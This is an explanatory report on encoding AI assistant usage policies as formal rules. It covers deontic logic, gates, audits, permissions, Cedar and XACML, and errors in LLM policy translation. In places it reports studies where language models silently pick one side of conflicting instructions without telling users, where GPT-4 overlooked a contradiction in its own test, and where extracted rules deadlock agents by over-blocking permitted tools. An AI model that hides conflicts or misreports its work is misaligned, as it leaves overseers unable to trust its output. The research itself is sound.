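3. An obligation persists in narrower circumstances as long as it is possible to meet it. So if an A is ruled out, the grade still ought to be "A or C", which now means C.

The student therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available and better. By the same reasoning, an assistant that missed the best answer could have a duty to give the third-best one.

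Kjos-Hanssen also worked out all the finite models of the strongest version of the 1997 system. In the only nontrivial ones, exactly one world is forbidden and the only obligation is to avoid it. One forbidden world is too few to represent R1, which forbids both a dose with a warning and a dose without one. Kjos-Hanssen verified all the mathematical claims in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### Gates and audits

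A gate that can block answers rarely needs to handle a broken rule. Under R1, it stops any draft that gives an ordinary user a dose, with or without a warning. R2 then makes a difference only for verified clinicians, and stating a dose to them breaks no rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a gate that also removes a rejected call from the record it monitors, so its later checks run as though the agent had never attempted the call.

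There are two main exceptions. First, a gate may not recognise "take two tablets" as a dose until the user asks a follow-up question. By then the message has already been sent, so the next one should contain the warning. Second, an agent can break a duty to act by doing nothing. ContrAgent can monitor a rule that the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, but without a deadline, the duty stays pending until the agent sends one.

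*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that sets deadlines for agents' duties. In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the company's head of information security. The program sends the agent a notice of this duty when it allows the installation. If the agent misses the deadline, the program escalates the matter.

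An audit, by contrast, is meant to find broken rules. R2 applies to every answer in the log that breaks R1, so every such breach an auditor's checker finds is a contrary-to-duty case. A checker that used the first KD translation would fail on exactly these answers.

### Rules that nobody can obey together

The assistant can avoid all the problems with R1 and R2 by never stating a dose to an ordinary user. It can't avoid a real conflict that way. Suppose again that the legal team requires a warning on every answer about medicines and the design team forbids warnings on all of them. The approaches treat such an answer as follows:

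| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| KD | A contradiction, from which every statement follows |
| Breach flags | At least one flag, with or without a warning |
| Unconstrained output | Everything is obligatory |
| Constrained output | Two alternatives, a warning or no warning |
| Defeasible rules without a priority | Neither obligation |
| Cedar | Deny, with or without a warning |
| Judge model | Depends on how the model weighs the rules |

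*Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) explains why letting a program combine only consistent obligations, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested, isn't enough to avoid the explosion in unconstrained output. Suppose a warning is both obligatory and banned. By weakening, "a warning or an advertisement" is obligatory too. This is consistent with the ban, so the program may combine them into "an advertisement and no warning". By weakening again, an advertisement is obligatory. Anything else could take the place of the advertisement, so every obligation follows even though no step combined inconsistent ones.

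Constrained output avoids this by keeping the two rules in separate sets, but someone still has to decide how to use those sets. *Credulous* output includes everything that follows from at least one set, so it contains both the duty to warn and the duty not to warn. *Skeptical* output includes only what follows from every set, so it contains neither. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, prefer the credulous approach because a skeptical reasoner would rule out obligations too early. Credulous output is useful for showing a policy writer the options, but an assistant can't use it as a list of things to do.

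To choose between the alternatives, the company needs more information, such as which team has more authority or which rule is newer. Even a complete ranking may not settle the matter. Parent and van der Torre discuss a case in which a priest orders someone to turn on the heating, a bishop orders him to open the window, and a cardinal orders him not to open the window if the heating is on. The cardinal outranks the bishop, who outranks the priest. There are at least three ways to apply this ranking:

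- He turns on the heating and opens the window, which disobeys the cardinal.
- He turns on the heating and leaves the window closed, which puts the priest's order above the bishop's.
- He opens the window and leaves the heating off, which disobeys only the priest.

The last option looks best here, but a program will choose it only if its method for applying priorities takes into account that obeying one order can trigger another. A policy with priorities must therefore also specify how to apply them.

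AgenticRei treats a priority as a separate part of the policy, which a higher authority can govern. In one example, a company forbids exporting regulated data, but a higher-priority rule permits it for agents with a credential from a named compliance authority. Joshi and colleagues say engines like Cedar can't express this. Cedar could probably produce the same decisions with an exception inside the `forbid` if another program checked the credential, but it couldn't record the priority.

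In Cedar, `forbid` always overrides `permit`, as Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean. This fixed priority settles a conflict between a prohibition and a permission, but not one between two duties. The legal team's rule becomes a `forbid` on answers without a warning, and the design team's becomes a `forbid` on answers with one. Together they block every answer about medicines. The company can detect this in advance because Cedar's tools can check whether a policy allows any requests of a given kind.

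A permission that never takes effect, such as R4 written as a separate `permit`, is easier to miss. *AutoCedar* (2026) counts two Cedar policies as equivalent if they permit exactly the same requests. Comparing the policy with an older version that lacked R4 would therefore show no difference, and the company might learn of the mistake only when a clinician complained.

### How language models handle conflicting instructions

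A judge model can return a verdict on conflicting rules without mentioning the conflict. Most of the evidence for this comes from models carrying out instructions rather than judging compliance. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles, such as representing both the buyer and the seller, and told them to treat both roles equally. When asked directly, the models labelled the roles incompatible in 72% of cases. When carrying out a task, they did so in only 22% of answers. Another 36% of answers mentioned some tension, and 42% gave no sign of a conflict.

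In 45% of the answers, the model followed one role. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of these favoured one side. In the buyer–seller case, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. The way the prompt combined the two roles affected how the models handled the conflict almost nine times as much as ordinary paraphrasing did. Another language model classified the answers, so the figures for subtle compromises are less certain than the rest.

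*ConInstruct* (2025) tested how models handle conflicting requirements within a single task. Commercial models were good at detecting the conflicts, and Claude models flagged them more often as the number of conflicts grew, but the models often went ahead without telling the user. A company that uses a judge model should therefore ask separately whether any rules conflict, because the verdict may not reveal a conflict.

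When two rules conflict, their form can also affect which one a model follows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for a result. Among answers that matched one of the descriptions, 87% followed a formal description over one in plain English, and 78% followed plain English over a set of worked examples, although the second figure varied a lot between models. Formal notation is unusually helpful in mathematical tasks, so the preference for it may be weaker with usage policies. But if the legal team writes its rule more formally than the design team does, a judge model might favour it for that reason alone.

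Conflicts also occur in published specifications. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's principle of assuming good intentions often conflicts with its safety restrictions, so different answers to the same request violate different principles. A judge model can mark any of these answers as a violation, but its verdict may not show that the assistant had no fully compliant option.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to look for such problems in the text of a specification. Language models turn each principle into a rule with a condition and a required result, both still in English, and sort the rules by topic. The legal and design teams' rules would have the same condition and opposite results, so comparing the rules within that topic should expose the conflict. The method drops a topic when the models differ too much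 in which rules they assign to it. This keeps the comparisons cleaner but could miss conflicts in the parts of a policy that are hardest to interpret.

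## What each approach does when no rule applies

Often a policy has no rule for a case. Suppose a user asks the assistant to recommend a brand of painkiller. R1 to R4 cover doses and dosing warnings, so the policy neither forbids nor explicitly permits the recommendation. A gate with only two verdicts still has to let the answer through or block it.

KD defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", but a program that uses KD can't infer from R1, R2 and R3 that the assistant may recommend a brand. The program treats the rules as premises, and these are consistent with either a ban on recommending brands or a permission, so neither follows. A generator gives a definite answer because the program treats the list of pairs as the whole policy, so if no pair leads to a ban, the policy contains no ban.

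### Negative and forward permission

Makinson and van der Torre call an act negatively permitted if the policy doesn't forbid it. In symbols, *x* is negatively permitted under condition *a* if (*a*, not-*x*) is not in the output of *G*. By this definition, the assistant may recommend a brand.

New facts can take away a negative permission. If nobody has checked an answer for a dose, out1 doesn't forbid a warning. Once someone establishes that there is no dose, R3 forbids the warning. Switching from out1 to out3 also removes the permission, because out3 forbids the warning even before anyone has checked. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) point out in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* that a system that derives more obligations leaves fewer negative permissions.

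Positive permission starts from the permissions that the policy grants explicitly. The medicines policy has only one, R4, which becomes the pair (*v*, *d*) in a separate set *P*. Determining what else follows from such a grant is difficult, and Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two ways of doing it.

Forward permission is for someone who wants to know "May I do this?" The program temporarily treats one explicit permission as an obligation, adds it to *G* and computes the output. Whatever comes out is permitted:

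(*a*, *x*) is forward-permitted if (*a*, *x*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ *Q*), where *Q* is empty or contains one member of *P*.

Permissions are limited to one at a time because they don't always combine. Someone may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive, but not to do both at once. Similarly, an agent that may read customer records and may email outsiders shouldn't automatically be allowed to do both in one task. Olszewski and colleagues note that Hansen considers the limit too strict, because permission to drink and permission to take a taxi should combine.

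Forward permission can also grant too much if the system allows weakening. In a medical example that Olszewski and colleagues adapt, one medicine is safe only when given with another. With weakening, permission to give both implies permission to give the first, which someone could take as permission to give it alone.

### The clinician exception

For a verified clinician, R1 as originally written forbids a dose and R4 permits one. To test for forward permission, the program adds R4 to the obligations. R1 then produces not-*d* and R4 produces *d*, and under out1 every formula follows from the two together. The program would classify the dose as permitted, along with everything else, including leaving out the warning.

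Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) addresses clashes of this kind, which make the whole code inconsistent in Makinson and van der Torre's theory. Stolpe treats a permission as a derogation, which in law is a partial repeal of another rule.

A company can look for such clashes before anyone asks for a dose. For each explicit permission, it runs the generator on the permission's condition and checks whether the output forbids what the permission grants. Makinson and van der Torre call a policy *cross-coherent* if it has no such clash for any permission whose condition could hold. The medicines policy is not cross-coherent, because the input *v* produces not-*d*.

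The simplest repair is to change R1's condition from ⊤ to not-*v*. For a verified clinician, R1 then produces nothing and R4 makes the dose forward-permitted. R2 still requires a warning once the answer contains a dose.

### Protecting a permission from later rules

Backward permission is for the person who writes the rules. Suppose the safety team proposes that the assistant must never state a dose for a child. Verified clinicians sometimes ask about children, and R4 lets the assistant answer them, so the new rule would forbid something that the policy already permits. Stating a dose for a child is therefore backward-permitted, meaning that the company can't ban it outright without contradicting a permission it has granted. In symbols:

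(*a*, *x*) is backward-permitted if (*c*, not-*z*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ {(*a*, not-*x*)}) for some forward-permitted (*c*, *z*) whose condition *c* is consistent.

Here *a* is "the question is about a child", *x* and *z* are both *d*, and *c* is "a verified clinician asks about a child". The formula comes from the 2003 version of Makinson and van der Torre's overview. The 2007 version adds (*a*, *x*) instead of (*a*, not-*x*) and requires not-*z* to be absent from the output. The 2007 formula would protect almost any act, including recommending a brand, and it doesn't match the explanation printed below it.

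The safety team may have good reasons to narrow R4, so a company should treat backward permission as a warning, not a veto. If the team wants to stop clinicians from getting children's doses, it should amend R4 openly.

### When nobody knows whether the user is a clinician

The repaired R1 has a gap. Suppose a user asks for a dose and the system has no record of whether she is a verified clinician. R1 now applies only if "not verified" follows from the facts, and it doesn't follow from a missing record. None of the four output systems produces a prohibition, although the policy's author surely wanted one. With the repaired R1, stating a dose has this status:

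| What the system knows | Negatively permitted | Forward-permitted | Backward-permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is a verified clinician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user is not a verified clinician | No | No | No |
| Nothing about the user's status | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, a checker that looks for a prohibition would allow the dose, and one that looks for an explicit permission would block it. The backward permission in that row means only that the company can't ban doses for everyone, because that would take away what R4 grants, so it doesn't answer the user's question.

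Leaving R1 unconditional and treating R4 as an exception avoids the gap. Olszewski and colleagues define an *obligation with exceptions* as one that the rules produce and that no explicit permission contradicts. In their example, a rule forbids parking and a permission allows it at weekends, so the ban holds on Monday but not on Saturday. Likewise, R1 would forbid a dose unless the user was known to be a verified clinician. Defeasible rules with R4 ranked above R1 give the same result.

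This definition needs a suitable output system. With out1, R1 and R4 still make everything forward-permitted for a clinician, including an answer with no warning. That permission would cancel R2, so the assistant could give a clinician a dose without a warning. The simplest system with a consistency check avoids this, because it never combines *d* with not-*d*. It lifts the ban on the dose and keeps the duty to warn.

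### Allowing or denying by default

A company could also close the gap with a general rule that forbids whatever the policy doesn't explicitly permit. This works well for an agent's tools, because the company knows which tools the agent has, and a new tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule permitting it. If the dose comes from a tool, a user of unknown status doesn't get it.

The same rule would block most ordinary conversation. R4 is the medicines policy's only explicit permission, so the assistant couldn't recommend a brand, give a pharmacy's opening hours or explain how vaccines work. The company could try to list every acceptable subject, but users would keep asking about others. Or the company could permit everything that no rule forbids, as the first line of the Cedar version does, but that would be allowing by default again.

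Major developers' published rules for chat models mostly allow requests by default. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies mainly list prohibited uses. OpenAI's 2025 specifications told the assistant to refuse a request only when a rule or an instruction with sufficient authority required it. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude to lean towards helping when the deploying business's instructions don't address a case, while staying within the spirit of those instructions. OpenAI was more restrictive about autonomous work, and from September 2025 its specification required the assistant to stay within an agreed scope.

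A company can also set different defaults for different subjects. R1, with R4 as an exception, denies doses by default, while the rest of the policy allows by default. The company must then decide which subjects are risky enough to need explicit permission. Users usually complain about a missing permission, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an answer has done harm.

Allowing by default is also riskier when a program can fail to recognise what a rule covers. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for access control, gives the example of web addresses. The same address can be written in several ways, so a request may match no rule because of its spelling, and a system that allows unmatched requests will let it through. The draft therefore strongly recommends denying unmatched requests unless the rules can match every form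 of the input. Nobody can guarantee this for rules about conversation, since there are countless ways to state a dose.

### How checkers report a gap

The following table compares what checkers return for the brand of painkiller and for a dose given to a user of unknown status, with R1 limited to users who are not verified:

| Checker | Brand recommendation | Dose, status unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Generator (out1) | No prohibition | No prohibition |
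| Amazon's solver | NO_TRANSLATIONS, or SATISFIABLE if the policy has a variable for brands | SATISFIABLE |
| Cedar, with no general permission | Deny | Deny |
| XACML | NotApplicable | Depends on how R1 treats missing data |
| Judge model limited to two labels | Probably "safe" | Either label |

In Amazon's product, SATISFIABLE can mean that either a fact or a rule is missing. Suppose the policy's only rule is the one about parental leave. The claim that an employee is eligible is SATISFIABLE if she works full-time and her length of service is unknown. It is also SATISFIABLE if she works part-time and has been there for 18 months, because no rule covers part-time staff. The two scenarios the product returns help to distinguish these cases. For the full-time employee, the scenarios differ in her length of service, so the chatbot can ask her about it. For the part-time employee, they can differ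 only in whether she is eligible, so no further fact would help and somebody has to complete the policy.

NO_TRANSLATIONS means the policy's variables don't capture some of the text. AWS advises customers to treat it as a warning sign and to add variables if the missing content matters. It can appear alongside a VALID verdict.

XACML, an older access-control standard that ACAL is meant to succeed, has separate verdicts for the two kinds of gap. Besides Permit and Deny, a program can return NotApplicable if no policy covers the request, or Indeterminate if it can't evaluate one, for example because a fact is missing. A separate program enforces the decision. According to OASIS, a "deny-biased" enforcer blocks a request unless the verdict is Permit, and a "permit-biased" one allows it unless the verdict is Deny. The company can therefore change its default without rewriting the rules, and can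 still see from its records which requests no rule covered.

Even NotApplicable is ambiguous. A 2004 message on an OASIS developers' mailing list describes three situations in which a program might return it. If another program has the relevant policy, a company would ask that program. If the policy's author listed only some actions and meant to deny the rest, the company would block the request. If the policy lacks a rule it was supposed to have, the company would fix the policy.

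ACAL also lets whoever writes a rule choose what happens when a fact is missing. If the user's verification status is marked as required and is missing, the result is Indeterminate, and the response can include the name of the missing item. The assistant could then ask for a licence number and try again. By default, the status isn't marked as required, and the program treats a missing status as an empty list of values. A version of R1 that checks whether the list contains "not verified" then doesn't apply, while one that checks whether "verified" is absent blocks the dose.

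A judge model that can reply only VIOLATION or SAFE cannot report that no rule covers a case. SAFE could mean that R4 permits the dose, that no rule forbids it, or that the model guessed the user's status. The company could add a third label for uncovered cases, but it would have to test whether the model uses the label consistently, since models already give different answers about when broad rules apply.

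Having the checker give the basis for each approval would also help. Olszewski and colleagues rank the reasons something can be permitted, from strongest to weakest: it is obligatory, an explicit permission covers it, or nothing forbids it. If the log recorded "R4 permits this" for some doses and "no rule forbids this" for others, an auditor could go straight to the answers where the assistant gave a dose to someone whose status nobody had checked.

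## Errors in translating written policies into formal rules

Conflicts, breaches and silence can cause problems even when rules are translated correctly. But the English policy first has to be turned into formal rules, and language models now do much of this work. Several research groups have tested the results, and most of the failures they report come from misreading a sentence, leaving something out or attaching a rule to the wrong action. These mistakes don't depend on whether norms can be true or false. However, the studies mostly left out the cases that trouble logicians, such as R2, so they don't show that the theoretical problems with norms are harmless in practice.

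### Code that runs but encodes the wrong rule

Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English sentences into reified input/output logic, written in Wolfram Language. He used a January 2024 version of the model in one long session, without repeated trials, and judged the results himself. The study therefore can't give a failure rate, and newer models would do better. It is useful as a catalogue of ways a translation can go wrong, with the code for each.

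One sentence requires a secretary to write in a manager's agenda whatever the manager is under an obligation to do. Wiles accepted the third version of the code, which includes these lines:

```
managerObligations = {"AttendMeeting", "ReviewReports", "ConductEvaluation"};
isManagerObliged[manager_, action_] := MemberQ[managerObligations, action];
```

The second line should test whether a particular manager has to do a particular thing, but it ignores the manager and only checks whether the action is in the list. GPT-4 then wrote a test with Dave, reviewing reports as the action, and Laura as the secretary. In a comment beside the test, it predicted that Laura would have no obligation, because Dave isn't a manager, but the program returned one. GPT-4 didn't point out the contradiction, and Wiles found it only when he was preparing the paper. The code also never checks that Laura is anyone's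 secretary, so it would impose the obligation on anyone in her place.

Two other translations that Wiles accepted were wrong. One was of the rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. GPT-4 wrote the rule itself correctly as a pair, apart from omitting times, but its function for applying the rule returned "true" for everyone. The correct answer was "true" in three of the model's four test cases, so the tests looked fine. In the remaining case, the program's output required Alice to leave although she was wearing a tie and wasn't blond.

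The other was for a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 abandoned the logic and wrote a direct check using live satellite data. The check measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would calculate that a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station was zero kilometres away.

The code for the fourth sentence, "Every man is obliged to run", worked, but it built into the rule the classification of a person as a man. If a company wrote R4 this way, it would have to edit every rule that mentions clinicians whenever it changed who counts as a clinician.

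None of the three translation errors came from treating norms as pairs, as input/output logic does. The pair in the tie example was right, and the other two translations contained no pairs. A Cedar rule or a formula for a solver could also ignore who the manager is. Wolfram Language did make the tie error harder to notice, because it leaves an expression it can't evaluate unchanged instead of stopping with an error. Wiles considers this behavior useful for reasoning about obligations, but here the program compared an unevaluated expression with "Undefined" and returned "true" because the two differed.

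### Rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues, whose gate greatly reduced violations in customer-service tasks, counted the defects in a larger set of extracted rules. The open model Gemma 4 read an airline's policy and a retailer's policy five times each. It proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. A program then compared each proposal with the list of available tools and their parameters, without looking at the policy again. It repaired or rejected 29 of the airline proposals (37%) and seven of the retail ones (13%):

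| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on a parameter that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no available tool can bring about | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |

The first defect came from a retail clause that tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has authenticated the user. But the agent authenticates users by calling one of two tools, which find a customer by email address or by name and postcode. The rule blocked both, so the agent could not authenticate anyone or use any other tool. A human employee would avoid this deadlock without thinking, because the instruction obviously doesn't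 forbid authentication itself.

The program finds such deadlocks with a table that lists, for each condition, the tools that can make it true. If a rule blocks one of those tools until the condition is true, the program removes that tool from the rule and leaves the rest of the rule in force.

The percentages count proposals, not distinct mistakes. The model read each policy five times, so it could make the same mistake five times, and it also repeated most of its sound proposals. Yu and colleagues merged duplicates and dropped proposals that appeared in too few readings, which left ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. They also drew a fresh set of proposals to see what would happen without any checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five resulting retail rules could not have worked.

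A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposals for the airline depended on parameters that the tools didn't have. It also produced a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used. None of those tools can authenticate anyone, so the rule would have blocked every call, but the program caught it along with the other six errors.

These checks are simple because Yu and colleagues restricted what the model could write. It had to choose conditions from a fixed list of 34 entries across three domains and put them in the form "block when …". When the model could write rules freely, it reversed some of them and blocked what the policy allowed. Yu and colleagues report that the restricted form eliminated this error. However, someone has to prepare the list, and the program rejects any proposal with a condition that isn't on it. The program also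 checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it misses those in which each of two rules blocks the tool that the other requires.

### Permissions that turn into duties

A translation can have no structural defects and still mistake a permission for an obligation. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, to translate 81 pages of policies from a university in Thailand. The model first sorted sentences into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and non-rules, which gave 443 rules. It then wrote the rules as formulas in first-order logic with deontic operators, and a fixed procedure converted these into SHACL shapes for testing the university's data.

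The model produced a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443 rules, or 79.2%. One of the researchers reviewed the other 92 by hand and concluded that first-order logic could express all of them. The difficulty came from the English wording, since most were long or compound sentences. One, for example, says both that students may join a waiting list and that the university shall serve them in order.

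That finding is weaker evidence about the theory of norms than it may seem. The 79.2% is the share of formulas with correct syntax, regardless of their meaning. The review checked whether a first-order formula could express each rule, not whether the rules together give sensible results after one is broken. The system also doesn't reason about exceptions. It labels 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, but a later program would have to apply the overrides.

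Kaewsawee and colleagues found that the model's sorting matched human labels for 86.9% of the rules. It did worse on permissions, labelling 22 of the 75 as obligations. This mistake can reverse a rule's practical effect, because the conversion to SHACL turns an obligation into a test that reports a violation when something is missing, while a permission produces only an informational note. For example, one of the university's rules allows students to live off campus from their second semester. If the model labelled it an obligation, the test would report a violation for every student who stayed on campus. The same mistake with R4 would put the assistant in breach whenever it withheld a dose from a clinician.

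The model almost completely failed to recognise permissions in lease contracts. On 200 clauses from a published benchmark, its F1 score for permissions was 0.038, compared with 0.784 on the university's rules. Leases often grant a permission with the words "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues suggest adding a vocabulary file for leases, like the one that matches the model's terms to the names in the university's data. But their system uses that file only at the last stage, after the model has chosen the wrong label, so the sorting stage would need its own instructions about how leases express permission.

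Stronger models seem to make this mistake less often. Horner and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4o and o3, translate 22 passages on complaint handling from the Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. In their final comparison, every obligation, permission and prohibition had the right label, though an early version of the prompt had produced such an error. The passages all came from one part of one code, so the result might not hold for documents with different conventions, such as leases.

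### Errors that depend on the representation

Misreading "shall" would damage a translation into any formal language. With other mistakes, the language affects how likely they are and whether anyone notices.

Horner and colleagues compared the models' rules with an expert translation of 52 rules. One fine-tuned version of GPT-4o produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. The models often included too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. They also failed to connect rules in different passages. For example, a supplier may close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models introduced a condition stating that the supplier had complied with clause (c), but none of the rules they wrote for clause (c) could establish it, so this ground for closing a complaint could never apply.

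The models also gave one fact several names, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a reasoning program treats as unrelated. When the researchers supplied a list of the names already in use, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Kaewsawee and colleagues had a similar problem. Only 174 of their 351 formulas used the names in the university's vocabulary before automatic matching raised the number to 304.

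The effect of a wrong name depends on the representation. A defeasible rule never applies if nothing establishes its condition. In SHACL, no record has a property with the wrong name, so a duty that uses it fails for every record, and somebody will soon notice. A prohibition that uses it passes every record, which is worse because nobody gets a warning. A missing fact can have equally uneven effects, as in the two Cedar rules that treat a missing confirmation flag differently. For confirmation and authorisation, Yu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that block a tool until a condition holds, since these keep blocking it if a fact is missing.

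Lost exceptions are also easier to notice in some systems than in others. Suppose a translation includes R1 and R4 but omits that R4 is an exception to R1. When a verified clinician asks for a dose, Amazon's product may return IMPOSSIBLE, a sign to the company that something is wrong with the policy. Cedar returns Deny, which looks like an ordinary refusal. Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their experiment because the passages contained few of them, so their results don't measure how well models translate such exceptions.

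Some mistakes can occur only in certain representations. A formula can misstate R1 as an axiom that no answer states a dose, but a generator cannot contain such an axiom. The authentication deadlock can occur only with a gate. An auditor applying the same faulty rule to a log would report false violations, but customers could still authenticate.

### Mistakes that people make too

Experts disagree about how to translate the same text, which limits the value of testing a translation against an expert's. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When the coders worked independently, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Horner and colleagues add that only a court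 can give an authentic interpretation of a law, and only for provisions that reach it in a dispute. A company has an easier task with its own policy, because it can decide what the policy means and rewrite any sentence its coders disagree on.

Expert translations can also be incomplete. The Australian code requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or wants urgent treatment. The expert version included only the first case. Some models included both, and the scoring counted their extra rules as errors.

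Two translations can share a mistake. The airline policy in Yu and colleagues' tests bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabin. The model's rule and Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules both blocked every use of the tool for updating flights, including upgrades that kept the same flights. When Yu and colleagues compared the two sets on recorded conversations, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals by the model's rules, including the mistaken ones. The mistake emerged when a judge model reviewed some of the refusals with access to the full policy.

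### What a proof establishes

One can also try to prove that a checker is correct, instead of comparing translations. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) does this with the proof checker Lean. A frontier model writes a formal specification of the policy's rules, then a verifier that tests an agent's actions, and then a proof that the verifier always agrees with the specification. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. A person still has to compare the specification with the English policy, but doesn't have to read the verifier's code.

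A small example shows what such a proof covers. This Lean code defines a breach of R1, a program to detect one, and a proof that the two agree:

```
def breachR1 (dose verified : Bool) : Prop :=
  dose = true ∧ verified = true

def checkR1 (dose verified : Bool) : Bool :=
  dose && verified

theorem checkR1_correct (dose verified : Bool) :
    checkR1 dose verified = true ↔ breachR1 dose verified := by
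  simp [checkR1, breachR1]
```

The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the specification is missing a "not". As a result, it makes stating a dose to a verified clinician a breach and allows the assistant to state one to anyone else. Lean can't detect the error because the English rule isn't part of the theorem. Adding a formal version of the English rule wouldn't solve the problem, because that version could also be mistranslated.

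The proof is still useful because it rules out a class of errors in the code. Suppose a specification of the rule about secretaries had limited the obligation to cases where this particular person is a manager who has to perform the action. GPT-4's program ignored who the manager was, so no valid proof could have shown that it met the specification.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a criterion for the translation step, which the proof leaves out. The English policy and the formal one should allow the same actions in every situation that can arise. Nobody can check this directly, because English is ambiguous and any automatic comparison is only probably right. Words like "sensitive" and "harmful" also need definitions that policies rarely give. The paper therefore raises the question of whether restricting the form of the English text or the formal rules could make the comparison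 more reliable.

Bhat and colleagues tested their system on 114 telecom support tasks with an agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent scored 32.17% without verifiers and 83.77% with Lean verifiers, close to the 87.70% it reached with hand-checked Python verifiers. These scores measure the agent's task performance rather than how faithfully the verifiers translate the policy. Both sets of verifiers also included checks based on the agent's past mistakes and on each user's request. With verifiers based on the policy alone, the agent scored 42.11%.

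Adding the checks based on past mistakes raised that score to 71.10%, partly because the policy was incomplete. It let the agent add *at most* 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required *exactly* 2 GB. A perfect translation of the policy would have allowed 1 GB, and a proof could only have confirmed that 1 GB complied. Some of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark, since the added checks came from the agent's failures on it.

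Vague policies made the verifiers too strict. In a separate safety test, one instruction prohibited agents from calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information". It didn't specify which information was necessary, so the verifiers applied it cautiously and blocked some legitimate actions.

### Tests for the remaining errors

To find errors that a proof can't find, a company has to compare the rules' behaviour with something outside the translation. The simplest method is to write pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In a pair for R1, the assistant states the same dose to an ordinary user and to a verified clinician. The Lean code above gives the wrong verdict in both cases. The cases should cover each condition of a rule, since the tests of the tie rule seemed to go well only because most of them expected the same answer.

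Someone who hasn't seen the code should write down the expected verdicts, and a program should compare them with the actual ones. GPT-4's prediction about Dave was correct, and an automatic comparison would have exposed the faulty rule immediately. Tests can be wrong too. When Wiles wrote rules for his robot guard dog, some of his tests failed even though the rules gave the right results. Such false alarms waste time, but they are easier to notice than a wrong rule that passes its tests.

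A company that has records of past conversations can also replay them through the rules. Yu and colleagues did this with a telecom policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler had turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule referred to real tools and parameters, so it passed every structural check. But in the replay it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. The same rule also banned restoring a phone line while a bill was overdue. That part blocked none of the 44 calls to restore a line, so Yu and colleagues could keep it and remove only the ban on payment requests.

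Replaying successful conversations mainly finds rules that block too much. If a rule never blocks anything, the agent may have obeyed it every time, or the rule may be unable to block anything. To tell which, the company needs to replay some conversations that it knows contain violations.

Neither method will reveal a clause for which nobody wrote a rule or a test. Yu and colleagues' compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy. In the retail tasks, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate involved two clauses that the compiler had never encoded. The researchers' hand-written rules had also originally missed both clauses. A company can look for such omissions by listing every sentence of the policy next to the rules that come from it. This is easy if each rule is linked to its source, as in Yu and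 colleagues' system and Kaewsawee and colleagues'. Somebody then has to decide whether each sentence without a rule needs one.

A judge model can help because it reads the original policy, including the sentences that the translation left out, but its verdicts need checking too. Yu and colleagues examined 77 cases in which the judge disagreed with their hand-written rules about whether a call was a violation. In 30 of them, the judge got facts wrong that the transcript settled. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old to cancel, although the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours. The hand-written rules were wrong in three cases, and almost all the others depended on how to read the policy's clause about confirmation. A company should therefore use such disagreements to select cases for a person to review, and shouldn't let the judge overrule the formal rules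 by itself.

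## Deciding whether a rule's conditions hold

Suppose the company has translated R1 to R3 perfectly. An ordinary user asks how much of a painkiller to take, and the assistant replies, "Take what your doctor usually gives you." The answer doesn't name an amount, but it tells her to take an amount she probably knows. If this counts as stating a dose, the answer breaks R1, and also R2 because it has no warning. If it doesn't count, the answer breaks no rule, and adding a warning would break R3.

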